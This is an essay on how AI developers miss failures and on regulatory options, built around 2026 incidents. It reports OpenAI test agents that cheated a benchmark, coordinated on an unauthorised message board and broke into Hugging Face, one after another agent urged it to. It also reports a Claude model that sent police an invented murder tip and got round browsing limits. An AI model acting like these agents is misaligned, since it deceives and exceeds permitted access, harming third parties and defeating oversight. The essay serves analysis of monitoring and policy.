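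| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the message board and decide that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, which erases the messages. Agents get back online and start a new board |
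| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity. It connects this to Hugging Face the next day, and tells the public the day after |

The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they had read online that the test also checked how agents got their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

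Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it. When the company announced the intrusion, nobody there knew which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were involved. OpenAI's first disclosure said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on 19 July was internal, but it came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

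OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert about it is false. Under that rule, staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

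The monitoring is compulsory for training and tests that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This lowers the threshold for safeguards during development. However, OpenAI still has to judge a model's capability to decide whether monitoring is required, so it could leave another underestimated model unmonitored.

### Anthropic's false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It had made this up, and the web page didn't include a description.

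Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Whoever listed the harmful actions had missed one. Letting the model read pages but not send anything would have prevented the false tip without anyone having to anticipate it.

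The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had not reached any investigator. The police called the delay of over two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm only because a spam filter outside Anthropic caught it, much as Hugging Face's defences had stopped OpenAI's agents.

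Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, describes the tip along with cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, obtained restricted data or got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of these cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and attributes most cases to persistence, where a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

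Anthropic had already searched its records for incidents twice that summer. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins at other organisations, but this scan missed some tests that had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff came across these tests in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence about break-ins, but a search for incidents of that severity can still miss a false police tip.

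By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It was also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that responds to attempts to escape a test environment by blocking the action, ending the task and alerting a person. Because it blocks the action first, the safeguard doesn't depend on how quickly somebody answers the alert.

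### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The third gap came to light without an accident. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes this threshold as a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve. It serves as an early warning, since faster progress leaves less time to assess each model.

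Anthropic assessed this risk in its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also addresses failures the company might have missed, with separate arguments that severe, unknown misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Writers of safety cases can easily omit such premises.

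In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the report had understated the acceleration and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about

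1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old one, which is just under a doubling. With a rate of 3, the same calculation gives 2.6, and with 1.3 it gives 1.24. These figures can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line, but they do make it hard to rule out.

METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't consider how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's models had also become too good for its tests to measure, so the report's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had changed its threshold by August, but METR still thought its conclusion was too low.

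On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its public share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the last date the risk report covered. At twice the earlier pace, models improve as much in 16 weeks as they used to in 32, so outside reviewers will have to work faster to stay as current as they were. Readers can't fully check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought the evidence could help other developers.

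### Unknown or neglected?

One reason to call the Hugging Face break-in an unknown failure is how new it was. The agents combined several software flaws that nobody had reported. Agents working on separate tasks also found one another, divided up the work and took on one another's goals. OpenAI wasn't the only organisation to be surprised. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes top researchers as caught off guard. If testers who specialise in dangerous abilities had the same problem, it is harder to blame the break-in on one company's carelessness.

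Most elements of these failures were already known. OpenAI's account illustrates reward hacking with a boat-racing program from about ten years earlier, which learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which OpenAI took part, had assessed the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside the companies that built them. OpenAI's staff then saw agents doing this in May. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for exploiting their environment.

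*What happened*, an account published on the newsletter site Substack, adds that the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, it had reported pausing a different internal model for similar but milder behaviour. The account also repeats media reports that people had warned OpenAI about its training methods, and an anonymous insider's statement that related incidents had been happening for a while. Both are weaker evidence because readers can't check who gave the warnings or how specific they were.

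The June alert may have looked less important to the staff on call than it does in hindsight. If 999 of every 1,000 such alerts were false alarms, letting the test continue may have been a reasonable decision under a bad procedure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is partly a test on a known answer, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

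Outside investigators can't settle the question yet. METR and Redwood Research, which researches how to control AI systems, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside their scope, so what the public knows about the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

On the available evidence, the break-in was mostly a neglected failure. Nobody could have predicted the agents' exact route, but closer monitoring and a rule for stopping the test could have worked against many routes, and OpenAI already had the monitors. The false police tip was neglected in a milder sense, because a team that worked through what an agent can send to a website would probably have thought of forms. METR had written about part of the problem with Anthropic's risk reports months before.

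This gives some support to the view that companies use risk management badly. It doesn't show that unknown failures are rare, because people recognise a familiar kind of failure more easily than a new one. So the incidents that come to light will tend to look like known risks that companies neglected, even if many of those still hidden are of kinds nobody has identified.

Better procedures may also leave the underlying problem in place. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. In one exchange OpenAI published, an agent decided it shouldn't attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent told it to. A faster alarm would limit the damage from such an agent without making it less willing to attack. OpenAI seems to accept part of this point, since it is also training its models to distrust unauthorised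 instructions.

### A check that worked

Two months after the break-in, OpenAI held back a model because of a failure it was looking for. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

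After tests in August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that an earlier Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it later concluded that the model had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

In both cases OpenAI had identified the danger and tested for it, and the result affected a decision that someone had to make anyway. OpenAI had no release decision to make about the research model behind most of the break-in, because it didn't intend to release that model. A company that relies on checks before release has no set point for checking a model it uses only internally.

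The shelving is good evidence that a listed check can stop a commercially valuable product, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI would have acted before July. OpenAI had just seen from the break-in what agents could do when they strayed from their tasks, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the same model would have passed in June. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. This is consistent with the delay having helped, but doesn't prove that it did.

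### Signs an assessor can watch for

An assessor can start by asking which activities nobody monitors, and why. In its August risk report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught.

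Anthropic later had a model read the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. This suggests the gap did little harm, but for eleven months Anthropic would have had no flagged messages to review, however much misuse there was. An assessor who sees a record with no incidents should ask for evidence that the recording worked, such as a planted test message that the system caught.

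Another warning sign is a repair that removes a symptom without explaining it. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had overloaded, it cleared their messages, but the agents had a new message board by the day it finished. The people who handled the outage didn't know what the board meant, although another team at the company had seen it in May. An assessor could check a sample of closed alerts to see whether someone found the cause of each one and whom they told.

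A developer that finds most of its own failures is probably searching effectively, while one that usually hears about them from victims or visiting reviewers probably has more left to find. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it, and Anthropic found its January break-in only because it was preparing records for METR.

Finally, an assessor can compare when failures began with when the company recognised them.

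| Failure | Began | Recognised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised internet access | 26 May 2026 | 20 July 2026, when OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face | 8 weeks |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | Up to 12 weeks |
| Claude's earliest known break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Contractor platforms without filters | May 2025 | About April 2026 | About 11 months |

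A month after its failure began, each company could have published a safety report that left the failure out in good faith, or mentioned it without understanding what it meant. A month without known incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Typical delays may be longer than those in the table, which can't include failures that nobody has found yet.

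## Choosing rules when safety cannot be shown

Governments must decide whether to regulate AI before anyone can show that its total risk is acceptable. The main proposals rest on different assumptions about the first serious failure that nobody anticipated. It helps to compare them by asking whether people would notice the harm, whether anyone could undo it, and whether money could compensate for it.

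| Harm | Would people notice? | Could anyone undo it? | Could money make up for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent pays a customer twice | Yes, in the accounts | Usually | Yes |
| A hiring tool marks down people who took a year off to care for a parent | Only if someone compares groups of applicants | Partly | Mostly, if someone can find them |
| A chatbot leaks customers' home addresses | Often late | No | Partly |
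| A model helps someone start a pandemic | Yes, though perhaps not the model's part in it | No | No |

### Paying for harm afterwards

Howell, who doubts that risk management can prevent harms nobody foresaw, prefers to rely on redress and insurance. An insurer can pay for a failure without having predicted it. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, recommends that governments apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence builds up, because waiting to add new ones has "option value". A government can add a rule later, but companies can't recover what they spent complying with a bad one. The same reasoning can also favour delaying a product whose release might cause irreversible harm.

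Insurance can prevent some harm as well as pay for it. An insurer that would have to cover a disaster has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Going without cover can also put a company out of business. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil in 2012, largely by cutting off the ships' insurance.

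AI developers may struggle to find that kind of cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Trout, now a fellow at a company that underwrites AI, adds that specialists and start-ups are beginning to cover these risks.

The law may also fail to compensate victims for unforeseen harm. In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Strict liability removes that obstacle by making a producer pay whether or not it was careless, but often with an exception. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A legislature that wanted compensation to cover unforeseen failures would have to drop this exception,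 and insurers would then charge more or refuse coverage.

The largest harms cause a different problem, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth £10 billion has a 1% chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only £100 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth £5 billion to society and £50 million to the company, so the company won't pay £1 billion for it.

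*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme for AI like the Price-Anderson Act, which has covered American nuclear plants since 1957. Each plant operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators pay into a shared fund. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has cost several times the roughly $16 billion this makes available. A shared fund can pay to rehouse people who had to leave a contaminated town, but it would be little use after a pandemic that killed millions.

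In *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (AEI, 2024), Howell writes that a government should prevent a release when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. She wants the government to compare the worst outcome of releasing the technology with the worst outcome of withholding it, including the benefits people would miss. She therefore disagrees with advocates of precaution mainly about when waiting stops being prudent, and she gives no test for that.

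### Making companies manage their own risks

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum object to fixed rules because regulators can't foresee every direction AI will take. For example, banning race as an input to a hiring tool does little if the tool learns to discriminate by postcode, and the ban may stop developers from measuring that discrimination. They would instead require each company to identify its own risks, write a plan for managing them, follow the plan and keep it up to date. They compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects people only while someone holds it.

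The approach makes the people who know most about the system responsible for finding its failures. Coglianese and Crum cite some evidence that this works elsewhere. In one study, toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it. In another, food poisoning fell after juice producers had to plan for contamination. Regulators could count the harm in both cases, so the studies are much weaker evidence that the approach works for a harm that the company hasn't thought of and nobody is counting.

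Companies can also write the plans as a formality. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms tend to "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, and therefore consider some form of auditing necessary. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its plan will miss any dangers the plan missed, as with the compliance audits in Illinois.

One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows how hard it is to maintain human oversight of an AI system. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her consistently. The employee responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. Perhaps so, but the reviewer would also have had to question whether a person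 can stay alert for hours while a car drives itself.

They recommend stricter duties for systems that can do more damage or have behaved badly. The strictest would require a regulator to approve the company's plan, which makes the leash close to a licence. A looser leash suits the first two rows of the table, where a company can find out that it was wrong and do better next time.

### Resilience

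The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case against relying on prediction in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, preventing particular dangers in advance, with resilience, "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". For example, a hospital that can run on paper records for a week can cope with ransomware, a flood or a faulty AI system. Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense when people understood a danger well and knew how to prevent it. When they didn't, money spent on imagined dangers would leave less for dealing with the real ones.

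Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to be central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they see aligning those models as only one defence among many. Kapoor and Narayanan make the case in more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When worms spread through the early internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Instead, software companies tested their code automatically, got better at sending out fixes and paid people who reported flaws. Attackers and defenders could both use the new tools for finding flaws, but defenders had better access to their own systems.

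Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was rough. For a while, 15-year-olds could take the biggest shopping sites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think schools, hospitals and power grids face a similar period now, and they recommend helping these institutions test their defences. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs these supplies whether or not an AI system gave the instructions.

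These biological measures apply whichever model helps the attacker, but they depend on knowing the attack's route. Someone who could make a dangerous virus without ordering DNA would get past the screening. *Searching for Safety* is about dangers nobody anticipated, whereas much of what people now call resilience still relies on anticipation, applied at a later step. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) covers both. It describes measures that help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards, and applies them to cases that include losing control to AI decision-makers.

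The more practical difficulty is that few people pay for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the American government, where many agencies have to cooperate and many people can block a decision. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives an economic explanation. Suppose ten shops use refund agents from the same supplier, and a shared team that could take over claims by hand would save each shop £30,000 a year on average. The team costs £100,000, so together the shops would be £200,000 better off. But no shop gains by paying for the whole team itself, and each would like the other nine to pay.

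A resilient society also has to survive the first failure and keep the means to recover from it. This is reasonable to expect with cyberattacks, because people can notice most of them and repair the damage, but much less reasonable for the last row of the table.

### A statutory duty to prevent harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends that British law require AI developers to prevent harm. It would combine this duty with targeted rules for known risks, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety. A duty defined by its result can cover failures nobody has listed, because a developer who harms someone can't argue in its defense that the danger wasn't in the regulations.

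Britain has imposed a similar duty on employers since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer on trial has to prove that it couldn't practicably have done more. Accidents at work killed 651 employees in 1974 and fewer than 150 a year in recent years, though part of the fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry.

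An inspector can visit a factory, see an unguarded machine and order the owner to stop using it before anyone gets hurt. Courts and inspectors also have decades of experience judging what is practicable in a factory, but almost none with frontier AI, so in the early years developers wouldn't know what the duty required. A vague duty might lead a cautious developer to do more than is useful and a reckless one to risk losing in court.

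It also matters who owes the duty. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent problems. The report adds that people often don't know AI played a part in a decision about them. An applicant who doesn't know that a tool marked her down can't complain about it.

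Enforcement abroad is harder still. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that these companies are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could still set conditions for selling a model there, but it couldn't inspect a training run in California. If the harm is irreversible, a prosecution afterwards doesn't help the victims, so the duty helps only if the prospect of prosecution changes what developers do or if someone can enforce the duty before the harm happens.

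### Stopping until someone shows that it is safe

Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose estimated total risk exceeds its expected benefits. They point out that most human projects have limited consequences. Even the worst bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, but nobody can confidently put a limit on the damage from frontier AI. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence at the present level of understanding.

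Precaution can protect people from a danger that nobody has foreseen, as it did with thalidomide. In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an application to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve it, first because the evidence of safety was thin and later also because she worried about nerve damage. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed at least 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey could keep the drug off the market without predicting the birth defects because the company had to supply evidence that it was safe.

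Kelsey could also tell the company what evidence to bring. No one can yet do the same for a frontier model, so "halt until safe" could mean halting indefinitely. The rule Collman and colleagues propose is more flexible because it compares risks with benefits, but the result depends on the risk estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% will want to stop today, while someone who puts it at 1 in a billion will think mainly about the patients who could die while a useful medicine is delayed.

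Enforcing a halt would be difficult too. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and they expect other countries to match a leading model within months. A serious ban might have to cover open-weight models, paid access to capable models and perhaps the movement of researchers. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

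Supporters of a halt can answer that advanced AI chips are a bottleneck because only a few factories make them. This is a good reply for now, but it weakens as the computing power needed for a given ability falls. Supporters can also point out that even a few months' delay is useful if someone uses the time well. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think good testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to treating restrictions as a substitute for resilience.

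### Testing a policy across many futures

Analysts who can't agree on a forecast can still compare policies. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts with the policies instead of a prediction. Mengesha explains that the method tests each candidate policy across hundreds of plausible futures to find those in which the policy fails.

The analysts first list what they are unsure about, such as how fast AI models improve or how long it takes to notice failures. They then use a computer model to calculate how each policy performs under many combinations of assumptions about these uncertainties, and look for what the bad results have in common. Finally, they change the policy to do better in those conditions and choose warning signs that the conditions are approaching. RAND researchers did this for a water agency in southern California. Its long-term plan did badly mainly when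 the region got drier, less rain reached the groundwater and climate change cut imported supplies more than expected. The agency could start watching for these conditions without knowing how likely they were.

A small invented example shows how the comparison works. The costs below include paperwork, delayed products and the damage from any failure.

| Policy | No serious unlisted failure | A recoverable one | An irreversible one |
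|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Listed-risk rules with incident reporting | 3 | 6 | 80 |
| Staged release with power to halt | 10 | 8 | 20 |

No policy is cheapest in every column. One way to choose is to calculate each policy's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best policy for that future:

regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost in the column

If a recoverable failure occurs, for instance, liability costs 10 and the best policy costs 6, so the regret is 4.

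| Policy | No serious unlisted failure | A recoverable one | An irreversible one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 0 | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Listed-risk rules with incident reporting | 2 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Staged release with power to halt | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will choose staged release. But suppose the three policies would lead to losses of 25, 22 and 20 if an irreversible failure occurred, because none of them makes much difference to such a disaster. The largest regrets would then be 5, 2 and 9, so the government should choose listed-risk rules.

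The choice therefore depends on the last column, which people know least about. Companies can report what compliance costs, and the incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much harm a recoverable failure does, but nobody has comparable evidence about an irreversible one. Still, the choice doesn't require a precise estimate. If the entry for staged release in the last column is 20, staged release has the smallest maximum regret whenever the entry for listed-risk rules is above 29. Two experts who estimate that second entry at 40 and 400 should therefore both choose staged release.

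Regret ignores probability, which is a serious weakness. With the original costs, staged release has a lower average cost than listed-risk rules if the chance of an irreversible failure is above about 10%, and a higher one if the chance is below about 3%. Between those figures, the answer depends on how likely a recoverable failure is. Someone who is sure that the chance of an irreversible failure is 1 in a million has no reason to choose staged release just to guard against one. The method is most useful to people who can't agree whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 5.

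The result also depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose we add a halt that costs 50 in every column. Its largest regret is 49, because liability would have cost only 1 if nothing went wrong. Staged release still has the lowest maximum regret. But if an irreversible failure were ten times as costly under every other policy, staged release would cost 200 in the last column, 150 more than a halt, and the halt would have the lowest maximum regret. Much of the disagreement between Collman and colleagues and their critics is about how costly an irreversible failure would be and whether a halt would cost only 50.

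After choosing a policy, a government can set conditions for changing it. It might shorten the stages if three years passed without any stage revealing a problem that testing had missed, and lengthen them if a serious failure got through the first stage unnoticed. Agreeing on these conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news.

Triggers have their own drawbacks. Mengesha warns that false alarms destroy confidence and create pressure to relax the standard, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up. Unless someone keeps collecting the data, the trigger becomes an occasional formality. Companies also dislike triggers because they limit managers' freedom to respond to competition. Triggers can loosen rules as well, and Mengesha notes that Anthropic had allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without such safeguards.

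Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file their plans for a given scenario, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control but failing to improve itself. If the developer plans to shut down servers that a hospital plans to rely on, the registry would reveal the conflict before a crisis. People still have to imagine the scenarios, but an agreement about who calls whom and who can switch off what would also help in a crisis that nobody foresaw.

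### Measures that don't need the failure named in advance

Several measures limit the harm from a failure even if no one foresaw it. Aviation and medicine have used most of them for decades, so there is evidence about where they do and don't work.

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users and watches what happens before giving it to more. Drug trials work this way. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental drug called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, a few minutes apart. Monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as high. Within a day all six volunteers were critically ill with failing organs, though all survived. Starting with a small group meant the drug injured six people instead of thousands, but British experts then recommended giving such drugs to one person first and waiting to see the effect, which adds only a little time to a trial.

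Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. Anthropic may have taken 12 weeks to recognise the false police tip. A developer that starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every week would have about 4 million by then. Longer stages delay the benefits and give competitors an advantage. Staging a public release also does not prevent a model from causing harm inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so the stages have to begin with internal use.

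A developer can also keep its decisions reversible. The shop could hold every refund for a day and cancel mistakes before sending the money, though the delay would annoy honest customers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, although this doesn't reverse what the model has already done. A developer that publishes the weights can't get the copies back. Publishing them has benefits, since outsiders can study the model and small companies can adapt it. A government might reasonably allow publication only after the model has been in ordinary use for some months.

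Incident reporting lets one organisation learn from another's narrow escape. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made nearly the same mistake and just missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

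Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that AI developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, to reveal new risks. A reporting duty can miss those risks if the law defines an incident too narrowly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the EU's reporting duty for developers of the most capable models depends on the definition of a "serious incident". To learn about failures the law does not list, drafters should also ask for reports of near misses and of behaviour that surprised the developer. This produces more reports to read, most of them unimportant.

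Reporting also fails when nobody recognises the harm. Thalidomide's effects stood out because such short limbs had been very rare in newborns. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to report the drug. If a chatbot made a common problem such as depression slightly more frequent, incident reports would probably not reveal the increase either. Researchers would have to compare the chatbot's users with similar people who didn't use it.

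Independent access lets outsiders look for failures that the developer lacks the incentive or ability to find. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A developer may fear that outsiders will leak its secrets or give its opponents evidence for a lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from cases in aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers, because they can show what they did. Documentation offers less protection to a developer that has something to hide, which is a reason to make access compulsory. Even with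 access, outside experts may miss failures because they share the developer's assumptions.

Regulators also need the power to stop a system when they can't yet explain what is wrong with it, and the willingness to use that power. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The American aviation regulator sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying, although its own analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after that crash, and the United States was among the last to do so. Airlines couldn't fly it in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing lost roughly $20 billion.

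The power to order a pause disrupts little until someone uses it. The disruption is then large and immediate, while the accident the pause would prevent remains hypothetical, so officials tend to wait for certainty. A rule can reduce this pressure to wait by naming in advance what will trigger a pause, who decides, and how quickly the company can appeal. Such a rule still can't prevent harm that is complete before anyone notices it.

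Finally, a government can set dates for reviewing its decisions. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and on condition that the company ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The drug stayed on sale until 2023 because its approval remained in force until the FDA finished the process of withdrawing it. If permission to run a powerful model expired each year unless the developer supplied new evidence, a developer that delayed would lose its permission. Letting safeguards expire in the same way would be risky, because a company could get rid of one by holding up the vote to renew it.
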